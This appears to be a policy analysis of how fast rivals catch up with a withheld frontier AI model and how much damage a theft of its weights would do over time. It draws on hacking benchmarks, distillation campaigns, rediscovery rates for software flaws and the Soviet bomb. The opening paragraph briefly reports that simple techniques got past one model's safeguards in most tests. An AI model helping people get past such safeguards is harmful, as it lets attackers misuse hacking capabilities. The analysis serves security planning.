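The first serious candidate was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu launched in August. It reportedly beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world security problems, but did less well on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. They also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in at least 64% of their simulated tests, so attackers could use most of its capabilities.

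Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 came near Mythos Preview without matching it. Abdullahi (2026) titled a report on Anthropic's own results *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, using "nears" rather than a stronger word. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, it begins in January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has a reason to stress how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, because it competes with Zhipu and campaigns for binding rules on powerful models.

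The clearest match so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot had tried to prevent this kind of result by removing hacking data before it published the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

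Because the ranges are new, Kimi's results do not show that it could repeat Mythos Preview's published scores. But if Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the earlier Preview, an open-weight model had reached the Preview's level by 4 November. That is between six and seven months after the announcement, and more than eight and a half months after mid-February, when Cloutier and colleagues assume that training ended.

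G therefore had several values in this case. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, so a stolen copy would have saved it little time. A criminal group that depended on open-weight models had to wait at least until August for something close, and probably until November for an equivalent. A theft in May would have given the group that ability three to six months sooner.

An earlier hold lasted a similar time. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text-writing model with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared misuse. That August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, which they had built from OpenAI's published description with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November. GPT-2 was cheap to copy and its method was public, so the case is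 weak evidence of how fast anyone could reproduce a frontier model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### Why a fixed level gets easier to reach

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that training a model to a given level costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a more capable model.

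At Ord's rate of a fourfold fall in cost each year, the access effect lets a competitor match a held model after one year with a quarter of the original budget. The performance effect, which favours the developers with the largest budgets, lets the original developer spend the full amount again and get a model that would have cost four times as much when the hold began.

The leading developers can therefore stay ahead indefinitely even though each model they withhold eventually loses its lead. If the best open-weight models steadily lag the best closed models by six months, they reach each new level six months after the closed models do, and a model held at that level then loses its lead over them. The performance effect benefits only the developer's next model.

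Running a model of a given level also gets cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. Its proposed regulation would initially cover only developers that use more than a certain amount of training compute, and the company wants to review that threshold every year for this reason, The Decoder reported.

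### What faster progress does to the lag

Several measurements suggest that frontier models improved faster in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. AISI uses a similar measure for hacking, but with a stricter success rate of 80%. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

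Epoch AI's index supports the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, above what the earlier trend predicted. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159 in April. A gain of 15 points in under seven months is nearly twice the earlier pace of 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revises its scores. For example, the score for OpenAI's o3 rose by three points between the October 2025 and May 2026 versions of the data.

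Whether this brings G closer depends on who speeds up. If a held model is 15 points ahead, a follower gaining 14 points a year needs about 13 months to reach it, and one gaining 28 points a year needs between six and seven months. But if only the leading companies speed up, their newest models will be further ahead when a hold begins, and followers will take longer to reach them.

Open-weight developers seem to have kept up with closed ones, at least in hacking. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, and it says the gap "has broadly held" since then. Closed models had made large jumps in the spring, so open-weight developers must have sped up as well.

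If followers' lag stays the same while progress speeds up, an early theft does more damage. With a six-month lag, if the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, the leading model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the followers' best model can. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. A thief who steals the model at the start of a hold has a six-month lead in both cases, but a much larger advantage during those months when progress is faster.

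## Independent rediscovery and the spread of research ideas

Developers that trail the frontier by only a few months must be learning or finding much the same methods as the leaders, because they could not work out how to build a better model from computing power alone. How long a held model stays ahead therefore depends partly on how long its developer's methods stay secret. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights calls this an insight's shelf life and describes two ways it can end. Independent progress may supersede the insight, so that today's best training technique is out of date in three years, or another party may discover the same insight for itself. RAND thinks that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay uniquely valuable for years.

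A method is of little use to a thief once a better one has replaced it, but it may still be the best available after a competitor rediscovers it. If that competitor also keeps it secret, a thief who knows neither company's work gains as much from stealing it as before the rediscovery.

### How ideas reach other developers

Publication spreads an idea fastest. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture used by nearly all of today's language models, and any developer could build on it. That year researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also published the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing these techniques after publication would have gained a thief nothing, but RAND points out that someone who had obtained them earlier could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

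Even if a developer stops publishing, its research ideas can spread when staff leave, which it cannot easily prevent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, and California law prevents most employers from barring staff from joining a competitor. A researcher who takes no files and obeys every confidentiality rule still remembers which approaches failed, and can save a new employer months of trying them.

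Ideas also spread by conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They rated spying through human contacts, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. More complex insights are harder to pass on. A custom training pipeline, for example, may need tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to convey in conversation. But RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

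Outsiders may also be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its benchmark results, its answers or how long it takes to reply. Other insights, such as a subtle training trick, leave no trace that a customer could notice.

Theft is the remaining way for research ideas to spread. RAND lists 44 ways that insights can leak or be stolen. A stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these could sell the idea to someone who has them.

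Withholding a model closes some of the channels through which research ideas spread. Customers cannot study its behaviour, and its developer will probably not publish the methods used to build it. But staff still leave and talk, and the more people work with the model in-house, the more of them know something worth passing on. A hold should therefore keep the methods behind a model worth stealing for longer, but not indefinitely.

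### What an announcement gives away

If a developer announces that it has a model with a new ability, rivals learn that the ability is achievable with roughly today's resources, even if they obtain no part of the method.

Suppose a rival has ten plausible research directions, one of which works, and each takes two months to test. If it tries them in random order, it will find the right one after 11 months on average. If an announcement lets it rule out eight of the ten, the average falls to three months. The time saved could be even greater in practice, because a rival that did not know that any of them would work might give up after four failures.

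Developers differ in how much they reveal when they withhold a model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it told its competitors that a language model could build sophisticated exploits unaided. The news came too late to help OpenAI much with GPT-5.5. It could have helped Zhipu and Moonshot, whose comparable models arrived months later, although nobody has shown that it did.

If a developer kept both the model and its existence secret, rivals would get no such help, and the catch-up date G would probably be later. A theft would then do more damage, and for longer, because the thief would be further ahead of everyone else. The thief would also learn that the ability was possible. Another drawback of secrecy is that defenders would not get the warning that an announced hold provides. Anthropic could hardly have run Project Glasswing without telling anyone that Mythos Preview existed.

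### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of a rival catching up after an announcement began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that accuracy improved both with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training recipe and hid the model's full reasoning from customers.

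DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. RAND uses the concept of reasoning models as its example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

DeepSeek's paper gives good evidence that the company worked out the central method itself. Its researchers started with DeepSeek's base model and rewarded it for reaching correct final answers in the required format, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. This experimental version's single-attempt score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. R1 itself also used a few thousand worked examples and further rounds of training. The paper also describes two approaches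 that failed, including a search method like those used in game-playing programs. A company that had stolen OpenAI's recipe would have had less reason to try them. Other groups soon reproduced the basic effect with small models. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, publicly acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

The dispute is about how much DeepSeek also gained from OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation from its models. DeepSeek later said, in the *Nature* version of its paper, that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately. RAND attributes DeepSeek's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models" without naming the models. DeepSeek's paper describes distilling R1 into smaller models, which is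 not evidence of copying from OpenAI. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, DeepSeek could not simply have trained on it. DeepSeek most likely found the reasoning method independently and applied it to a base model that had benefited somewhat from OpenAI's earlier work.

The case does not show how long other methods could stay secret. OpenAI had revealed that its method worked and roughly what kind it was. Developers also apply the method after the main stage of training, and RAND notes that such techniques can bring large gains without the expense of full retraining. A method that brought gains only through a new training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would take longer to copy.

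DeepSeek was also much better equipped than its reputation suggested, and few others could have used the same hint as quickly. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of its base model, not earlier research and experiments. RAND cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

### How often others find a secret software flaw

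Rediscovery of AI methods is hard to measure, because companies rarely disclose what they have found or when. Rediscovery of software flaws is better documented. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw for which nobody has released a fix. An intelligence agency that knows of one can use it to break into computers until someone else reports it and the software's maker fixes it. Agencies have to decide whether to keep such a flaw secret or disclose it, based partly on how likely others are to find it.

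*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, used the records of a private research group it called BUSBY, covering 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. By the end of that period, about 40% of the underlying flaws had become public, including eight that BUSBY disclosed itself. Outsiders had found and disclosed about 36% of all the flaws.

The study's best-known result is that a median of 5.76% of the remaining flaws became public each year. To calculate this, Ablon and Bogart divided the period into one-year intervals, removed the flaws that had become public in each interval, and measured what share of the rest became public in the next. The yearly figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. For 90-day intervals, the median was 0.87%.

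The same study also supports a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart fitted a model with a constant risk of discovery to 127 of the exploits and estimated an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). That average implies that outsiders find about 13.5% of the surviving flaws each year, more than twice the headline figure. The gap arises at least partly because the yearly calculation included flaws that rewritten code had removed and flaws whose status was uncertain, while the model excluded them. The headline figure is also a median, which gives little weight to the worst years.

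In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws. The share was 21.9% for Android (77 of 352) and 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798). OpenSSL's share was 3.4%, based on only two duplicates.

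Herr and colleagues' rates are the share of flaws that received a second report between the first report and the day the flaw became public. They are not yearly rates, although Herr and colleagues call them annualised and compare them with the 5.76%. If Google fixed a flaw after two months, anyone else had only those two months to report it, so the yearly rate for a flaw that stayed secret could be higher than 12.7%. It could also be lower, because people hunting for rewards search the same popular products with similar tools, while a group such as BUSBY may look for different flaws in different ways.

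Both studies miss cases in which an adversary finds the same flaw and tells nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that critics of government secrecy are most concerned with a slightly different question from how often flaws become public. A developer withholding an AI model has similar difficulty telling whether rivals have built a comparable model and not released it.

### What AI has done to the rate

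Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI tools have made rediscovery much more common, although it does not give a new yearly rate. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) reported in April, in the mailing-list discussion *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. An engineer at the software company Red Hat had seen the same thing during embargoes, when finders keep a flaw secret while its maker prepares a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, replied in May that maybe a third of the project's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complaining of "enormous duplication" caused by people using the same tools.

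Bagnall's estimate is the easiest to compare with the older data, since it measures roughly what Herr and colleagues measured.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Share of a secret stockpile that becomes public in a year (median) | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Yearly rate implied by an average life of 6.9 years | About 13.5% |
| Herr and colleagues | Share of flaws with a second report before they become public | 12.7% |
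| Bagnall | Share of valid Samba flaws reported more than once, 2026 | Maybe a third |

An informal remark about one project can't establish a general rate, but broader records also show many more people finding flaws. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 newly disclosed flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of distinct people and groups credited with finding them rose from 3,987 to 10,326. Where they could date the code, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October as in 2025. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

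If the risk of discovery for each flaw in a secret stockpile had risen in the same proportion as reports of old, severe flaws, the 5.76% yearly rate would now be roughly 30% to 48%. That is probably too high. Lbath and colleagues could date only 2% to 3% of flaws outside the Linux kernel, and flaws that survived in a stockpile may be harder to find than the average old bug. The researchers also caution that few records name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI.

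AI tools do not all find the same things, either. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models could find flaws that other AI systems had already discovered, when given the files that contained them. Four scans by the same model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one scan. Splitting the scans among different models found even more, because the flaws they missed only partly overlapped.

AI developers may likewise arrive at the same methods at nearly the same time if most of them use comparable models to propose and test ideas. A company that uses its withheld model for research might be an exception, because that model may find methods that its rivals' models would miss.

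### What a constant rate does to the value of a secret

A yearly rediscovery rate can be turned into the chance that a secret is still safe. Suppose that in any year there is a probability p that someone else finds a secret nobody else has found so far. The chance that it remains unmatched after one year is 1 − p. It must then survive the second year, with the same chance, so after t years

chance still unmatched = (1 − p)^t.

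We can also write this result with a continuous rate λ. In a very short time dt, the chance of discovery is λ × dt, so the probability S that the secret is still unmatched falls by λ × S × dt. This gives S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ = −ln(1 − p). The table applies this formula to the two rates from Ablon and Bogart and to the lower end of the rough calculation for 2026.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Unmatched after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
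|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | 94% | 84% | 74% |
| 13.5% | 87% | 65% | 48% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% |

Now suppose that s years have passed and nobody has found the secret. The chance that it lasts another t years is

S(s + t) ÷ S(s) = e^(−λ(s + t)) ÷ e^(−λs) = e^(−λt).

The answer does not depend on s, the number of years already passed. If nobody has found the secret after three years, the expected time until someone does is still 1/λ, as it was on the first day. As long as each month of exclusive use is worth the same, an undiscovered secret is worth as much to a thief after three years as on the first day.

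Under steady catch-up, by contrast, a rival gets closer every month, and the time saved by a theft is G − t. The next table compares the two cases, each with an expected wait of 24 months at the start.

| Month of the theft | Steady catch-up, G = 24 | Constant rate, still unmatched | Constant rate, as forecast at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months saved | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 14.6 |
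| 24 | 0 | 24 | 8.8 |
| 36 | 0 | 24 | 5.4 |

The last column multiplies 24 months by the chance that the secret is still unmatched. A developer planning a hold can expect a theft in the third year to do less damage than an earlier one, because someone will probably have found the secret by then. But if the third year arrives and nobody has found it, the forecast no longer applies, and the developer should protect the secret as carefully as on the first day until it has evidence that others have caught up.

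The flaw data fit a constant rate of discovery fairly well. At that rate, with an average life of 6.9 years, outsiders would find a quarter of the flaws within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three quarters within 9.6. Ablon and Bogart observed 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years, so the first quarter were found somewhat sooner than predicted. Herr and colleagues also found that early discoveries were common, with more than 60% of the duplicates in Chrome and Android coming within a month of the first report.

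One explanation for the early losses is that some secrets are easier to find than others. This makes old secrets more valuable, because a secret that rivals have not found after a year of trying may be one they are bad at finding. Suppose half of a developer's secrets are easy, taking rivals an average of six months to find, and half are hard, taking an average of five years, and the developer cannot tell which are which. On day one, the expected wait for a secret is 2.75 years. After one year, rivals will have found most of the easy secrets, and 86% of those left are hard. A remaining secret can then be expected to last about another 4.4 years.

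The rate of rediscovery can also rise during a hold. More researchers may take up the problem, someone may publish a result that makes the missing step obvious, or AI tools may make searching easier, as seems to have happened with software flaws. A developer that noticed these changes would have good reason to expect rediscovery sooner, even if no rival had matched it yet.

A secret can also lose its value without anyone discovering it. In Ablon and Bogart's data, programmers had removed about 10% of the flaws while revising code, without knowing they were there. The researchers they interviewed said that such changes ended more exploits than independent rediscovery did. Similarly, an AI method can become obsolete when a new architecture removes the need for it.

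Progress in AI probably combines both patterns. Much of a held model's lead comes from training compute, better data and many small improvements. Rivals can make up that part steadily, so the time-saved formula suits it reasonably well. But if the model also depends on one unusual insight, rivals may approach its level and then stall until one of them finds the missing idea. The developer might see them get closer for a year and wrongly expect them to match its model within months.

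### The atomic bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a test of how well experts can predict how long a secret will last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the science administrators who oversaw the American project, advised that a country with good technical and scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought catching up could take as long as 20 years. In July 1949 American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

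The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. The US government also published a general account of the project in August 1945, revealing which broad approaches had worked. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, and that without it the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

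If the Soviet Union would have needed six or seven years from 1945 to build a bomb without the stolen design, then by the time-saved formula a theft in 1945 could have saved up to that long. The theft saved only one or two years because the design was not the main obstacle. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium, and Holloway considers the supply of uranium decisive for the timing.

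The American government later tested how hard it was to design a nuclear bomb. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one using only public information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. By the end of 1966 the team had completed a design for a plutonium bomb, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025). The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another, unspecified country could get the bomb.

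The physicists named two advantages over the scientists of the Second World War. They could read a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors published since 1945, and they knew that a bomb could be built. To avoid giving them more hints, the laboratory let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer with a surprised look.

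Popular accounts overstate how certain it is that their bomb would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that the government blacked out the key parts of the evaluation. The remaining text suggests that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and that the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. He concluded that there was no evidence of success beyond a remark that one participant recalled decades later. The National Security Archive's newer documents weaken that conclusion. They include a State Department notice that describes the design as workable and a briefing in which the laboratory's James Frank said that the experiment had succeeded, but neither gives the technical evidence. The physicists were also unusually able, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists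 would have managed it.

Designing a weapon on paper was a small part of the work of building one. The experiment's planners identified plutonium production as the major expense, estimating that 50 kilograms would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, along with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that powers the explosion, the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

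Ideas can therefore spread widely while a shortage of materials still holds countries back. Computing hardware is a similar bottleneck for AI. A rival may know exactly how a held model works but lack the chips to train an equivalent, in which case publishing or rediscovering the method will not bring G much closer.

A shortage of chips is easier to overcome than a shortage of plutonium, however. Chips are commercial products with many ordinary uses, and a developer can rent them over the internet from another country. Better methods also reduce the number needed. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as RAND estimates, a rival with a tenth of the computing power needed today to reproduce a withheld model would have enough in about two years without buying more chips. A bomb designer can reduce the plutonium needed only so far, because a nuclear explosion requires a minimum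 amount.

The comparison with atomic espionage is weakest for the theft of weights. Fuchs could hand over a description of the bomb but not the plutonium to build one, whereas stolen weights are more like a finished bomb. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies a thief could run at once, but the thief would not face anything like the four years Soviet engineers spent turning a stolen design into a weapon.

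## How the kind of pause changes the speed of catch-up

How fast the damage from theft falls depends on who joins the pause, because a withheld model loses its lead only if someone else keeps building better ones. The lags of a few months between developers date from years when nearly all of them worked at full speed, and a pause is meant to change that.

| Who pauses | Who still advances | Route to the held model's level | How theft damage moves |
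|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its competitors everywhere | Their own research, and distillation from each other's released models | Falls within months |
| All US developers | Chinese developers | Their own research, with fewer new American models to copy | Falls, probably more slowly |
| Every major developer, under a verified agreement | Nobody above the agreed ceiling | None that the agreement permits | Does not fall |
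| Every major developer except a hidden cheat | The cheat | Secret training or theft | Falls slowly for the cheat and not at all for others |

A short calculation shows how much the catch-up date G can move. Let L be the number of months a rival would need to reach the held model at its normal pace, and let r be the fraction of that pace it keeps up during the pause. Each month the rival makes r months' worth of progress, so it catches up in month

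G = L ÷ r.

If the pause ends before then, after P months, the rival has made r × P months' worth of progress and covers the rest at full speed:

G = P + (L − r × P).

The next table applies this to a three-year pause and a rival six months behind. As before, a theft in month t saves G − t months.

| Rival's pace during the pause | Catches up in month | Saved by a theft in month 1 | In month 12 | In month 24 |
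|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 12 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 24 | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| A tenth | 38.4 | 37.4 | 26.4 | 14.4 |
| None | 42 | 41 | 30 | 18 |

The better a pause works, the longer the withheld weights keep their value. If rivals stop completely, a theft after two years saves more than three times as much as a theft in the first month would have saved without a pause.

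### One company holds while its competitors continue

When only one company holds back, r is 1 for every rival, and G is the normal lag. Anthropic held Mythos Preview while OpenAI, Zhipu and Moonshot carried on working, and OpenAI nearly matched it within weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate of the normal lag from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, stealing a withheld model would stop saving an American competitor time within a few months, and a Chinese competitor within about a year.

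Amodei gave the figures while explaining why a six-week delay was a serious sacrifice. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model in November 2026. It delayed this until January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights while there were no new weights to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

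A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay set Anthropic back at all, since the company might have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to use its computing power on their later training anyway. Another reader replied that a false public statement of this kind would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward.

Even a genuine delay may change little. The AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might unfold, estimated that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. A training run that starts in January can use what the company's researchers learned in the meantime, so the resulting model may be nearly as good as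 the one Anthropic would have had by then without a delay. If the 42-day delay pushes capabilities back by three days, Anthropic makes up about 93% of the lost time.

A rival could therefore get six weeks closer to the models Anthropic sells but only a few days closer to its research. That research keeps improving during the delay, and it could also be stolen then.

### When the developer keeps improving its models in secret

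The argument for easing security depends on the withheld model being the best one a thief could take. If the developer keeps building models, the newest one becomes the target, and the decline in damage from theft starts over.

Suppose a company finishes a new internal model every four months, and each one is six months ahead of its rivals on the day it is ready. Stealing the newest model on that day saves a rival six months. The saving shrinks by a month each month, to nearly two months just before the next model arrives, and then returns to six. Each model loses its value to a thief after six months, but by then the company has a newer one, so the saving never reaches zero, however long the company goes without releasing anything.

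Whether this happens depends on what the developer has paused. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways for the US government to slow its companies. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. Such a ban would produce no new targets, whereas a rule that only delayed public releases would let the cycle continue out of public view.

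Another kind of rule makes a new model temporarily more valuable to a thief than to its owner. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months from the end of training.

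A thief would not follow the nine-month rule, so someone who stole a model on the day its training ended could use it for AI research nine months before any law-abiding American company could. The rule may still be worth having, but it makes the security of the newest model more important, because a thief would gain the acceleration that the developer had given up.

### What rivals lose when they cannot query a model

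Withholding a model also slows rivals who would have trained their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. How much this lengthens G depends on how much rivals gain from the practice, which is disputed.

Chinese developers have done a lot of distillation, if Anthropic's accusations are right. According to Anthropic's figures, collected in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, four Chinese firms had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Operators linked to Alibaba accounted for more than 28 million of these exchanges in about six weeks of spring 2026. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that the newest model is considerably more useful to a distiller than the one before.

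*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and reports that it saves them a lot of time and money. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June and the advisory in September, so Moonshot must have used that data within about three months of Fable 5's release.

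However, the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek published R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list cannot explain how the original R1 caught up with o1-preview.

Experiments show that a small model can learn a great deal this way, though not equally in every subject. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with three billion weights on the worked solutions of three commercial models. The Llama model then answered between 52% and 55% of the school-level arithmetic problems in GSM8K correctly, compared with 3% after training on only questions and final answers. On the harder MATH benchmark, the worked solutions raised its score from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Summaries of the reasoning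 also helped, though less than the full reasoning, so a company that hides its model's full reasoning makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

Large developers gain less than these figures might suggest, because they already have capable models and need their own reinforcement learning to improve them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled answers as mainly a way to get started. The larger gains come afterwards, when a model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Another model's answers help little at that stage. DeepSeek showed with its experimental version of R1 that a developer can skip the distilled start, although training is then less efficient.

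Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's first accusations company by company. It found that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter, but that MiniMax and Moonshot might together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. Even so, Interconnects did not consider distillation crucial to these companies' abilities, and doubted that its effect could easily be expressed as a number of months.

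The companies might also find substitutes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* treats distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good training data. China has few firms that pay experts to write such data, but more could start up if developers wanted to buy it. On this view, delaying or restricting the release of American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Technology groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance should need distillation less because they have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later distillation figures weaken that last point, since Alibaba's are the largest.

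Benchmark scores cannot establish how much distillation helps Chinese models catch up. SCSP reads Epoch AI's index as showing a gap between the best American and Chinese models of about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine by November 2025. The gap widened during 2025, when, according to the security agencies, the distillation campaigns were fully under way, but it might have widened further without them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. Export controls on chips are another cause, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

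Epoch AI offers the most usable estimate. Its weak guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times over, without closing it. We can turn this into a rough delay. Take "several" to mean three, and suppose that a rival with a fixed budget loses the whole benefit. It must then wait until the cost of reproducing the held model has fallen to a third. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the wait in years is

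ln 3 ÷ ln f.

At Ord's rate of a fourfold fall each year, the wait is nine and a half months. It is 12 months at the slower, threefold rate considered earlier and five months at the faster, fifteenfold one. A real rival would probably wait less, because it could spend more and could still query older models. Withholding a model therefore seems likely to delay rivals by months rather than years.

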